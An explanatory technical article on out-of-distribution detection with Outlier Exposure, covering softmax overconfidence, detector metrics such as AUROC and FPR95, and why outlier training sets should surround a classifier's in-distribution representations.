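# Building an outlier training set that surrounds the in-distribution representations of a machine learning model

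## Detectors that learn from outlier examples

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that are unlike a model's training data. A classifier for photographs of skin lesions will eventually receive a picture of some other skin condition, or of no lesion at all, and a detector should flag that picture before a doctor relies on the classifier's answer. Many detectors use only the ordinary training data. Others also train on examples of outliers, an approach that *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) named Outlier Exposure (OE). The hope is that the model will also flag kinds of outlier that were absent from its training. How well it does so depends heavily on which outliers it is trained on.

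### Why a classifier always has an answer

A neural network classifier works in two stages. Most of its layers turn the input (the pixel values of a photograph, say) into a vector, often of several hundred numbers. This vector is the input's *representation*. Every layer produces some such vector, but the word usually refers to the penultimate layer, the one just before the class scores. The last layer then computes a score $o_j$ for each class $j$, as a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation $h(x)$ plus a constant:

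$$o_j = w_j \cdot h(x) + b_j$$

A function called softmax turns these scores, or *logits*, into class probabilities. With $K$ classes,

$$p(y=j \mid x) = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{o_i}}$$

Three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling every logit raises the top probability to 87%. The class probabilities always add up to one, so none is left for "none of these". *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) points out that making them add up to one presumes a closed world in which each input belongs to one of the $K$ classes.

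The last layer divides the space of representations among the classes with flat boundaries, and the formula contains no term for where the training data lay. The regions fill the whole space, so some of them stretch to infinity. Farther out in such a region, its class's lead over the others typically grows, so the top probability rises as the representation moves away from the training data. A similar effect, in terms of the input itself, has been proved for ReLU networks, the standard kind.

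*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) shows a picture of rocks that an image classifier labelled as a baseball. The paper addresses *open space risk*, an earlier term for the risk of labelling inputs that are far from any training example, and argues for measuring distance in a network's features instead of in pixels. An adversarial image, altered almost invisibly so that the network misclassifies it, is very close to a training image in pixels, so it could count as distant only in some other space. Bendale and Boult used the vector of class scores, which they call the penultimate layer, so in older papers that term may not mean the layer before the class scores.

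An obvious remedy is to reject an input whenever its highest class probability is low, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, so this probability is not a reliable measure of confidence. Real digits tended to get even higher values, however, so ranking inputs by top probability still helped separate digits from noise. But a threshold on this probability doesn't close off the regions that the classifier assigns to each class. Bendale and Boult found that thresholding helped somewhat with unknown classes but didn't solve the problem of "fooling" images, which other researchers had constructed to get high probabilities while resembling nothing in particular.

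### What counts as outside

An input is *in-distribution* (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the task's training data. A new photograph of a cat, taken in the same way as the training photographs of cats, is ID even though the model has never processed it. An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from any other distribution that the detector's builders want it to flag. The definition depends on what the builders want flagged because almost any two collections of data differ somehow.

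Much of the research uses CIFAR-10 as its ID data, which consists of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) separates far OOD data, such as noise or the house numbers in the SVHN dataset, from close OOD data, such as the photographs in CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes. Close cases are plausibly harder and more dangerous. The paper's example is an automated diagnosis system that classifies a new disease, with high confidence, as one of the diseases it has labels for. It can also be debatable whether close data is OOD at all, since CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks and CIFAR-10 has one for trucks.

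Data can depart from the training distribution in two ways that need different treatment. In a *semantic shift*, the input belongs to a new class, such as an animal that was not among the training classes. In a *covariate shift*, the class is familiar but the conditions have changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. For medical images, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group among the things that can change while the diagnosis stays the same.

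*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, that leaves the distribution of labels given inputs, $P(Y \mid X)$, unchanged. Definitions of semantic shift differ. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) requires $P(Y \mid X)$ to change while $P(X)$ stays fixed. Taken literally, this excludes the standard case, because photographs of a new animal also change $P(X)$. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines semantic shift as a change in the distribution of labels, $P(Y)$, that also changes $P(X)$, which fits practice better.

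Most work on detection aims to detect semantic shift, as Yang and colleagues note. This is sensible because a good classifier should still recognise a car at night. They allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where it may be right to refuse any input that deviates from the training conditions, and for game-playing systems that are not expected to work in other environments. However, *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that leading methods rely so heavily on covariate shift that they easily flag known objects under new conditions.

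The *outlier set* is the collection of examples that a model receives in training as instances of out-of-distribution input. These examples influence what the detector learns to reject. If the set contains night-time photographs of cars, training will push the model to reject cars at night. If it contains only blurred pictures while the in-distribution pictures are sharp, the model can learn to rely on blur and may accept sharp pictures of new classes. The set may be an *auxiliary dataset* of existing real data, or it may consist of *synthetic outliers*, which the builder makes by perturbing training data or by sampling from a model.

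The outlier set also has to be separate from the outliers used to test the detector. Otherwise, the test measures how well the detector recognizes outliers it has already seen. Hendrycks and colleagues define the two sets as disjoint. They trained their CIFAR detectors against 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection from the web, after removing every image that also appears in the CIFAR datasets. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) instead describes the original formulation as permitting partial overlap with the test distributions, but its own benchmark takes training outliers and test outliers from separate groups of datasets.

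### The training objective

Nearly all detectors of this family minimise a sum of two terms. In the notation used here, $f(x)$ is the network's output for $x$, $D_{in}$ is the ID distribution and $D_{out}$ is the distribution from which the outlier set comes:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{in}}\big[L(f(x),y)\big] \; + \; \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{out}}\big[L_{out}(f(x'))\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for the task. For a classifier it is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log f_y(x)$, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The second term is an average over outliers, and it is small when the network's output on them is what the designer wants for outliers. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. At zero the outliers have no effect, while at a very high value the network would handle outliers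 correctly but lose accuracy on its own task. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, values they chose on separate validation outliers so that classification accuracy barely fell.

The paper's formula is slightly more general than the one above, because the outlier loss may also depend on the output for an ID example. This is needed for models that estimate how probable an input is and have no class labels. For these models, the loss compares the log probabilities of the ID example and the outlier, and penalises the network unless the ID example's is higher by a margin.

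For classifiers they used the cross-entropy between the network's class probabilities and a uniform distribution:

$$L_{out}(f(x')) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log f_k(x')$$

Suppose there are ten classes. If the network gives an outlier 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others, the loss is about 4.15. If it gives every class 10%, the loss falls to $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, the lowest value possible. Gradient descent therefore flattens the probabilities on outliers, while the first term keeps them peaked on ID data. In practice, each training step draws a batch from both sources. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates detectors on photographs of plant disease, repeats the outlier data until it is as long as the ID data. After training, the detector scores a new input using only the network's output, for instance by taking the negative of the highest class probability.

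The outlier term has three common forms:

- The *confidence loss* is the one just given, which pushes the class probabilities on outliers towards uniform.
- Prior Networks, which Malinin and Gales (2018) introduced in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, output a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, and learn to make it flat on outliers (all parameters equal to 1), so that an unfamiliar input need not look the same as a familiar one that falls between two classes.
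- A *reject class* is an extra output, number $K+1$, to which training assigns every outlier.

All three operate on the network's outputs, and most later research does too, according to *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026). But the outputs are computed from the representation, so if an outlier and an ID photograph have the same representation, no final layer can give them different scores.

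### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each input an outlier score and flags the input as an outlier if the score exceeds a threshold. The two most common measures of detector performance are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the threshold varies. AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher outlier score than a random ID input, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of the positives.

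An invented detector with 20 ID images and 20 OOD images shows how they work:

| Outlier score | ID images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 |

Pairing every OOD image with every ID image gives 400 pairs. Each of the 18 OOD images that score 0.90 outscores 19 ID images, which makes 342 pairs. The OOD image at 0.30 outscores 12 ID images, and the one at 0.05 outscores none. The OOD image therefore scores higher in 354 of the 400 pairs, so the AUROC is 88.5%.

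FPR95 for the same detector and data depends on whether OOD or ID images count as positives. If OOD images are the positives, the detector must flag 19 of the 20, so it has to flag everything scoring 0.30 or higher. That includes 8 ID images, so FPR95 is 40%. If ID images are the positives, the detector must accept 19 of the 20, so it has to accept everything scoring up to 0.50. That includes 2 OOD images, so FPR95 is 10%.

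Papers differ on whether OOD or ID is the positive class. Hendrycks and colleagues count OOD as positive in the OE paper. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) counts ID as positive, and so does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found papers that cite one another but use different conventions without saying so, and proposed writing FPR95-ID and FPR95-OOD to keep them apart. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, add that some papers never state which class is positive. An FPR95 figure can't be compared with others unless its convention is stated. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign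 of the scores leaves it unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show.

In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, the top class probability separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%. For a model that tags parts of speech in newspaper text, it separated that text from weblogs with an AUROC of only 61%.

A detector can perform poorly despite a respectable AUROC. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, which adjusts the input and the softmax to sharpen the contrast between ID and OOD, on a network trained on CIFAR-10. They fixed a single threshold so that ODIN wrongly flagged 5% of the CIFAR-10 images. At that threshold, it missed 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small object photographs, and 50.9% of the SVHN house numbers, even though its AUROC on the house numbers was 89.9%. The 50.9% is an FPR95 with ID as the positive class, and it is a better guide than AUROC to what a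 user of that detector would experience.

### Where the outliers come from

Outliers for CIFAR-10 were easy to find because someone had already collected tens of millions of web photographs at the right size. Wang and colleagues found suitable outliers harder to find for large image datasets with many classes. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes two cases outside image classification. A system that translates from a less widely spoken language may have no large and varied body of outlier text to train on. For a system that listens for defects in industrial machines, recordings of healthy machines are plentiful, but defects are rare, and a varied collection of them could take years to gather.

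## Why the outlier set must surround the in-distribution representations

When outliers are scarce, it matters a great deal where the available ones lie relative to the ID data. The case for surrounding the ID data has four premises:

1. Training determines the detector's boundary only where outliers constrain it.
2. Outliers close to the ID data constrain the boundary more tightly than distant ones.
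3. A side with no outliers stays open.
4. The network has to be able to tell the outliers from ID data.

Suppose the representation were a single number and the ID data lay between −1 and 1. With one outlier at 10, a detector could accept everything below 2 or everything below 9 without making a training error. Moving the outlier to 1.5 forces the boundary to lie between 1 and 1.5. The detector could still accept −1,000 without making a training error, because there are no outliers below −1. A second outlier at −1.5 would force a lower boundary between −1.5 and −1. An outlier at 0.5 would be useless or harmful, since the detector could reject it only by also rejecting the ID data around it.

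The third premise is the least certain, because networks generalise and a detector may therefore reject inputs on a side where its training set had no outliers. But the training objective does not require this, and a representation of several hundred numbers has far more than two sides to cover.

### A hundred outliers in two boxes

In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee et al. (2017) illustrated the effect of distance in two dimensions. They drew two classes of points, each from its own Gaussian distribution, and trained a small network with the confidence loss. For the outlier set, they first drew 100 points from the square $[-50,50]^2$, then repeated the experiment with 100 points from $[-20,20]^2$.

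The large box has an area of 10,000 square units, so it contains about one outlier per 100 square units. The small box has an area of 1,600 square units, so it contains about one per 16. A random point is on average about 5 units from the nearest outlier in the large box and 2 units in the small one.

How much this matters depends on the size of the classes. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav et al., 2019) used a similar set-up, with class centres at (−10, 0) and (10, 0) and a standard deviation of 1, and counted anything more than 3 units from both centres as OOD. The ring between 3 and 5 units from a class centre has an area of about 50 square units. It would contain an average of 0.5 outliers if they came from the large box, with a 60% chance of containing none, compared with an average of about three if they came from the small box.

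The network trained with outliers from the large box still made overconfident predictions near the two classes, while the one trained with outliers from the small box was confident only where the ID data lay and had "zero confidence" in the rest of the large box. Lee and colleagues expected that enough outliers from the large box would give the same result as the small box. Matching the small box's density would take 625 outliers.

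### Close, but distinguishable

Experiments on images also favour close outliers. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) trained two networks on CIFAR-100 with three alternative outlier sets: SVHN house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs, and images generated to resemble CIFAR-100 closely. On a separate test set, the generated images helped most and the house numbers least.

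Adding more outliers does not necessarily make up for their being far from the boundary. Ming, Fan and Li (2022), in *POEM*, tripled the number of randomly chosen outliers for a CIFAR-100 network, and FPR95 (with ID as the positive class) barely changed, from 19.25% to 19.19%. Selecting outliers near the estimated boundary reduced it to 15.14%. They also proved, for a simple model with Gaussian data, that a bound on the error rate falls as the outliers get closer to the boundary on average. However, the boundary in that model is flat, so the theorem supports choosing outliers close to the boundary but has no bearing on whether they should lie on every side of the in-distribution data.

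An outlier set can also be too close to the ID data. In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) repeatedly used the current network to score candidate outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. They sorted the candidates from most to least ID-like, skipped some fraction at the top, and trained on the next ones. The table gives FPR95, with ID as the positive class, averaged over six test datasets.

| ID data | None skipped | Hardest eighth skipped | Hardest three quarters skipped |
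|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.07% | 1.30% | 2.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.24% | 1.69% | 5.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.38% | 26.91% | 38.56% |

The hardest outliers worked best for house numbers, but skipping the hardest eighth worked better for the two CIFAR datasets. Chen and colleagues attribute this to near-duplicates of CIFAR images in the web collection, since training on those effectively teaches the network to reject in-distribution data. When they instead drew outliers from a shrunken version of ImageNet, which has far fewer near-duplicates, the hardest outliers worked best for all three datasets.

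### Covering every side

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the argument, in which the outliers really do surround the data. The ID data come from a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions with centre $\mu$, and the detector is a ball: it accepts $x$ if

$$\|x-u\| \le r$$

for a learned centre $u$ and radius $r$. To work well, $u$ has to be close to $\mu$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, estimating it from ID data alone takes about $d/\gamma^2$ examples, where $\gamma$ measures the margin between ID and OOD data.

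Outliers are then added on a sphere around $\mu$ that is somewhat larger than the region the data occupy. Their density must be at least a fixed fraction of the uniform density everywhere on the sphere, so that no side is empty. With enough of these outliers, about $d/\gamma^4$ ID examples suffice. For $d = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma = d^{1/8} \approx 3.2$, the number of ID examples needed drops from roughly 1,000 to roughly 100.

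The outliers help because a ball with a misplaced centre will contain some of them on the side it has shifted towards, and training penalises this. Very distant outliers lie outside both the good ball and the misplaced one, so they don't help correct the centre. If one side of the sphere had no outliers, a ball could shift in that direction without penalty. Real in-distribution data don't form a single ball, though Chen and colleagues say the analysis extends to mixtures of Gaussians.

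Abbasi, Shui and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Metrics for Differentiating Out-of-Distribution Sets*, show what an uncovered side looks like for a less convenient shape. Their ID data are the "two moons", a standard toy dataset in which each of two classes forms a crescent. A network trained on the moons alone confidently assigned test points that were clearly outside both crescents to one class or the other. They then added a reject class and compared two outlier sets:

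- In the partly protective set, the outliers were bunched together and covered only part of one crescent. The network still confidently misclassified test outliers near the uncovered parts.
- In the protective set, the outliers followed both crescents closely. The network assigned the same test outliers to the reject class, along with the regions away from the crescents.

The outliers that gave only partial protection were close to the in-distribution data, so closeness alone was not enough. Vernekar and colleagues found that even in two dimensions, a generative model trained to produce boundary outliers left part of the boundary uncovered.

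Something similar may explain an uneven result in Lee and colleagues' image experiments. They trained one network on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, with CIFAR-10 as the outlier set, and another the other way round. They then tested how well each network detected LSUN, a dataset of scene photographs that neither had used in training, while accepting 95% of its ID data. Training with outliers raised the share of LSUN images detected from 46.3% to 100% for the SVHN network, but lowered it from 14.0% to 10.5% for the CIFAR-10 network, even though the latter detected 99.8% of house numbers. Lee and colleagues suspected that house numbers don't effectively cover the other kinds of outlier. That seems plausible, but they didn't measure coverage, and the network may just have learned to recognise digits.

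One way to avoid bunching is to choose outliers that differ from one another. *DOS* (2023) clusters candidate outliers by their representations and trains on the most informative one from each cluster. The paper reports that this reduces average FPR95 by up to 25.79% with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. Choosing diverse outliers only helps if the candidates include suitable ones. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023) argues that we can't assume a collected dataset includes the boundary outliers, since it may be infeasible to specify and gather them in advance.

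The word "boundary" is also ambiguous here, since it can mean the boundary between two classes or the outer edge of the ID data. *BOOD* (2025) creates outliers by pushing an ID representation until the classifier assigns it to a different class, and then a few steps further. Outliers made this way probably lie mostly in the directions of other classes, so they may not cover the side of a class that faces away from all the others.

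### Off the manifold and beyond the data

Almost every possible arrangement of pixels looks like static. According to the *manifold hypothesis*, real images lie close to a surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) concludes that covering the boundary takes both outliers just off the manifold and outliers on the manifold but just beyond the data.

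The ID data can be pictured as a blot of ink on a sheet of paper, where the paper is the manifold. Outliers can lie off the paper, slightly above or below the blot, or on the paper just past the edge of the ink. A detector trained with only the off-paper outliers could learn to accept the whole sheet, while one trained with only the on-paper outliers could learn to accept everything directly above and below the ink.

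For handwritten digits, Vernekar and colleagues made off-manifold outliers by moving a training image a short distance in a direction perpendicular to the manifold:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta v$$

Here $v$ is a random perpendicular unit vector, and $\beta$ is a random distance between 0.1 and 1. This mostly altered the background pixels. For on-manifold outliers, they used a model that compresses each digit to eight numbers and can convert such numbers back into an image. They chose points at the edge of the region containing 95% of the training data and converted them into images, which mostly altered the strokes of the digits.

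Off-manifold outliers are much harder to cover completely. A digit image has 784 pixels, and the manifold of digit images has eight dimensions, which leaves 776 perpendicular directions at every training image. Placing one outlier on each side of the image along each direction would take 1,552 outliers per image, even without diagonal combinations. Yet the paper reports that a few outliers per image were enough for good detection. This is encouraging, but the experiments used only small greyscale images of digits and clothing.

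### The propagation hypothesis

An outlier set that surrounds the data can still leave most of the space outside the data empty. In Lee and colleagues' small-box experiment, the network was trained on no outliers beyond 20 units in either coordinate, yet it had low confidence out to 50. They suggested that the effect of the boundary "might propagate" to the rest of the space.

Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) hypothesized in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* that, in practice, teaching a network to be uncertain near the boundary of the training data is enough to make it uncertain across the whole OOD space. They could not sample evenly from everything outside the training data, because that would require a uniform distribution over an infinite space, which does not exist. Instead, they added random noise to training inputs and trained the network to give a wide range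 of possible outputs for the noisy versions.

They supported the hypothesis with Lee and colleagues' work and their own experiments, including one in which a network predicted a curve from a single input. The training data lay in two bands, and the network learned to make uncertain predictions outside them. But with a single input, each band has only two ends, which noise can easily cover. Neither this experiment nor a two-dimensional picture is strong evidence about representations with hundreds of dimensions.

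The idea that a surrounding set is sufficient remains a hypothesis, and it can fail. Vernekar and colleagues found that a network trained with the confidence loss on boundary outliers alone assigned high confidence to many distant points, so whether the set is sufficient depends partly on the training objective.

### Why surround the representations

The outliers need to surround the ID data in representation space, because the last layer receives only the representation. An outlier constrains the last layer's output at the point where the network maps that outlier, which can be far from where pixel distances would suggest. For example, a builder could surround each photograph in every direction of pixel space with thousands of differently corrupted photographs, but the network may map them all to one small region of representation space. They would then cover only one side of the ID data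 in the space where the last layer draws its boundary.

Images with very different pixels can also have similar representations. A photograph of a wolf differs from every training photograph of a dog in nearly all its pixels, but a classifier may well give it a representation right beside those of the dogs. The wolf photograph would then be a boundary outlier for that classifier, but making small changes to dog photographs would not produce it.

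Abbasi and colleagues judge an outlier set's coverage at the penultimate layer, where they assume that each class occupies its own lower-dimensional region. If a classifier assigns almost all of an outlier set to two of its ten classes, the set probably leaves the other eight uncovered. The coverage metrics they propose are based partly on this idea.

In their paper on generating outliers, Vernekar and colleagues object to detecting outliers by their representations. They point out that whether an input is OOD depends on the distribution of inputs, and that a method that works on representations is only as good as the features the classifier learned. They are right about the definition, so the input distribution should determine which examples belong in the outlier set. But what the last layer can learn from those examples depends on their representations.

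The network may map an unfamiliar input into the middle of the in-distribution region, a problem known as *feature collapse*. Similarly, *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) warns that outliers built directly in representation space may overlap with normal data if the representations don't separate normal from abnormal well enough.

Representations also change during training. The outlier loss affects every layer being trained, so it can move the outliers and the ID data apart, and a set that surrounded the data at the start may no longer do so at the end. This is a reason to reselect the outliers during training, as the methods of Chen and colleagues, Ming and colleagues and *DOS* do.

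### A checklist for the outlier set

- Every example is something the detector should flag. The set contains no ID data, near-duplicates of ID data or familiar objects under conditions that the model should tolerate.
- The network can separate the outliers from the ID data, and training on them doesn't noticeably reduce its accuracy on the original task.
- Many of the outliers have representations close to the ID region, with little room for a loose boundary in between.
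- Every class has outliers near it, including on the side that faces away from the other classes.
- The set includes outliers off the data manifold as well as realistic ones that lie on it, beyond the data.
- The outliers still surround the ID data in the representations of the trained network.
- The set also includes some distant outliers, unless tests with the chosen objective show that rejection extends outwards without them.

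## Why the space outside the training distribution cannot be listed

A builder can't meet that checklist simply by listing everything outside the training distribution and sampling from the list. The training data don't determine what counts as outside, and even with a clear definition there would be far too much to cover.

### Training data do not define the outside

A training set contains only examples from inside the distribution, so someone has to decide where the distribution ends. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show how arbitrary that decision can be. They brightened CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps and ran a classifier on them. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. The training data doesn't determine at which step the photographs become out-of-distribution.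 At the highest factor, it is even debatable whether a washed-out picture of a dog should still be labeled "dog".

Defining ID inputs as those inside the convex hull of the training examples (the smallest convex region that contains them all) would exclude almost all ordinary test examples in high-dimensional data such as images, according to earlier work cited by Guérin and colleagues. One ImageNet benchmark relies on human judgement instead, using only images that two annotators both considered OOD. This leaves out the debatable images, and the images people find difficult may not be the ones a network finds difficult.

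A third option is to call a set of inputs OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. This definition is unambiguous once the threshold is fixed, but it applies to sets of inputs, not to single ones, and the same set can be OOD for one model and not for another.

Guérin and colleagues would prefer monitors to flag whatever the model gets wrong, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. To compare this goal with OOD detection, they used the known labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector on 27 OOD datasets and two network architectures. When the OOD data came from new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. The errors it missed were all on ID images. For brightened, blurred and adversarial images, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

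The 93% depends on the mix of test data. Suppose a classifier mislabels 80 of 1,000 ID images, and the test also includes 1,000 images of new classes. A perfect OOD detector catches 1,000 of the 1,080 errors, or 93%. With only 100 images of new classes, it catches 100 of 180, or 56%. With any mix, it still misses the model's errors on familiar inputs.

Defining the outside as the inputs the model gets wrong wouldn't make an outlier set much easier to build, because the errors are unknown until the model exists and change as it trains. Both definitions place inputs from new classes outside, since every label the model could give them is wrong. New classes are therefore the least controversial inputs to include in an outlier set.

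Radar images provide a more extreme example. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of a network to recognise ten classes of object in simulated radar images with heavy added noise. They flagged a test image as an outlier if its representation was unusually far from its nearest neighbour among the representations of noisy simulated images. They set the distance threshold so that it would flag about 1% of those noisy images. The ranges below cover the four networks they chose for closer study.

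| Test images | Flagged as outliers | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1.3–1.6% | 93.7–96.1% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48.3–92.0% | 91.0–99.1% |
| Real, from a similar angle | 15.8–32.1% | 69.0–87.2% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 81.6–95.6% | 26.3–80.7% |

The networks flagged far more of the clean simulated images than of the real images from a similar angle, but they classified the clean images more accurately. On the 114 images from a steeper angle, a small sample, the network that flagged the most was also the most accurate. Across all 50 networks, the share of images accepted as in-distribution had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy on only one of the four datasets.

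Rainey and colleagues conclude that OOD detection can't serve as a proxy for a model's performance. They tested one detection method on one architecture, and their results include a partial exception. On real images from a similar angle, all four networks were more accurate on the images they accepted than on those they flagged (76.3% versus 52.2% for one network).

The clean simulated images are OOD by the formal definition, because their distribution differs from that of the noisy training images. But putting them in the outlier set would train the network to reject images that it classifies with at least 91% accuracy.

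### Covering every direction takes too many outliers

Suppose the builder has decided what counts as outside and wants outliers on every side of the ID data. If a representation has $d$ numbers, "every side" means every direction from the centre of the data in $d$ dimensions. Assume that each outlier covers the directions within 30 degrees of its own, so that the trained detector rejects anything that leaves the ID region in those directions. The covered directions form a round patch on a sphere, called a spherical cap.

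The cap fits inside a hemisphere whose radius is $\sin 30° = 1/2$ of the sphere's radius. Surface area in $d$ dimensions scales with the radius to the power $d-1$, so the cap's share of all directions is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\sin 30°)^{d-1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2^{d-1}} = 2^{-d}$$

Covering every direction in $d$ dimensions therefore takes at least $2^d$ outliers. In two dimensions, each outlier covers 60 of the 360 degrees, so six are needed, two more than the bound. For $d = 10$ the bound is 1,024, and for $d = 128$ it is about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Even with perfect placement, 80 million outliers could cover every direction in at most 26 dimensions.

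This calculation leaves out several things, most importantly that networks generalise between outliers. The 30-degree angle is an assumption, and the result is extremely sensitive to it. If each outlier covered everything within 60 degrees, the bound for 128 dimensions would fall to about 170 million. If each covered everything within 89.6 degrees, 129 well-placed outliers would be enough, because 129 flat boundaries can enclose a region in 128 dimensions. The builder cannot know the right angle before training, and it probably differs between directions.

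Representations may also have a low effective dimension. If the representations of all inputs varied along only 10 of the 128 directions, the bound would drop to 1,024. This has to hold for all inputs, not just the ID data, because an unfamiliar input could differ from the ID data along one of the other 118 directions.

The last layer reduces the number of directions further. A ten-class classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between ten logits, so at most nine directions in representation space affect them. But after training, an input whose representation differs from an ID example's only along the remaining directions gets the same class probabilities as that example.

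Other simplifications make the bound too optimistic. It assumes that the ID data form a single cluster around a centre, but real classes may form separate clusters or curved shapes like the two moons. Outliers that cover every direction from that centre could still leave the gaps between clusters uncovered.

The counts are even larger outside representation space. In the digit experiments by Vernekar and colleagues, each 784-pixel image is described by eight numbers and has 776 perpendicular directions. This count assumes that the eight numbers move the image in eight independent directions, which means that the matrix of partial derivatives of the pixels with respect to those numbers has full rank. If the rank is lower, there are more perpendicular directions.

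Even with an outlier on each side along each of the 776 directions, a diagonal that combines them all equally is about 88 degrees from the nearest outlier. Placing an outlier within 30 degrees of every direction would take at least $2^{776}$ outliers, or roughly $4 \times 10^{233}$. Since a few outliers per image were enough in practice, either each one was effective well beyond 30 degrees, or the test outliers occupied only a small part of the space. The bound therefore rules out covering the space by brute force, but it doesn't predict how many outliers a real network needs.

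### What learning theory rules out

Learning theorists have studied whether an algorithm could do without outliers and learn to detect OOD data from ID examples alone. Leaving aside confusions between ID classes, they measure a detector's error as

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_{in} + \alpha\,R_{out}$$

where $R_{in}$ is the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects, $R_{out}$ is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts, and $\alpha$ is the proportion of OOD inputs in use. A problem is a collection of possible pairs, each made up of an ID distribution and an OOD distribution. The problem is *learnable* if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error on every pair in the collection, given enough ID examples.

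Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is not learnable if the in-distribution (ID) and OOD data can come from any pair of distributions. One reason is that when the same input can come from either distribution, the better decision depends on how common OOD inputs are, which can't be estimated from ID examples alone.

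Ruling out overlap isn't enough. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for distributions that never overlap, under three conditions on the detectors that the algorithm can choose from:

- For every input, at least one of the detectors rejects it.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept.
- The detectors have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that they can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way.

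Neural networks of a fixed size usually have a finite VC dimension, which guarantees learnability in ordinary classification but not in OOD detection.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that the problem remains unlearnable even when the detectors are unrestricted and the number of examples needed can vary from one distribution to another. They start with ID data spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an algorithm that produces a detector from a finite sample. They then cut a tiny gap out of the ID distribution, move its probability elsewhere, and put all the OOD data at one point in the gap.

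The sample would almost certainly have missed the gap anyway, so the algorithm produces the same detector in both cases. To avoid errors in the second case, the detector has to reject the point in the gap. But the gap could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it would have to reject nearly everything there, including the ID data in the first case. Every algorithm has an expected error of at least $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ on some pair, which is 25% if half the inputs are OOD.

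Both papers assume that training includes no outliers, but the argument extends to many outlier sets. It holds even if the algorithm makes random choices, and an auxiliary dataset unrelated to the position of the gap is another source of randomness. It also applies to synthetic outliers made only from the training examples, because the algorithm could have made them itself. Such outliers can still be very useful in practice, but they add no information about where OOD data will turn up, so their value comes from the builder's assumptions about the shape of the ID region.

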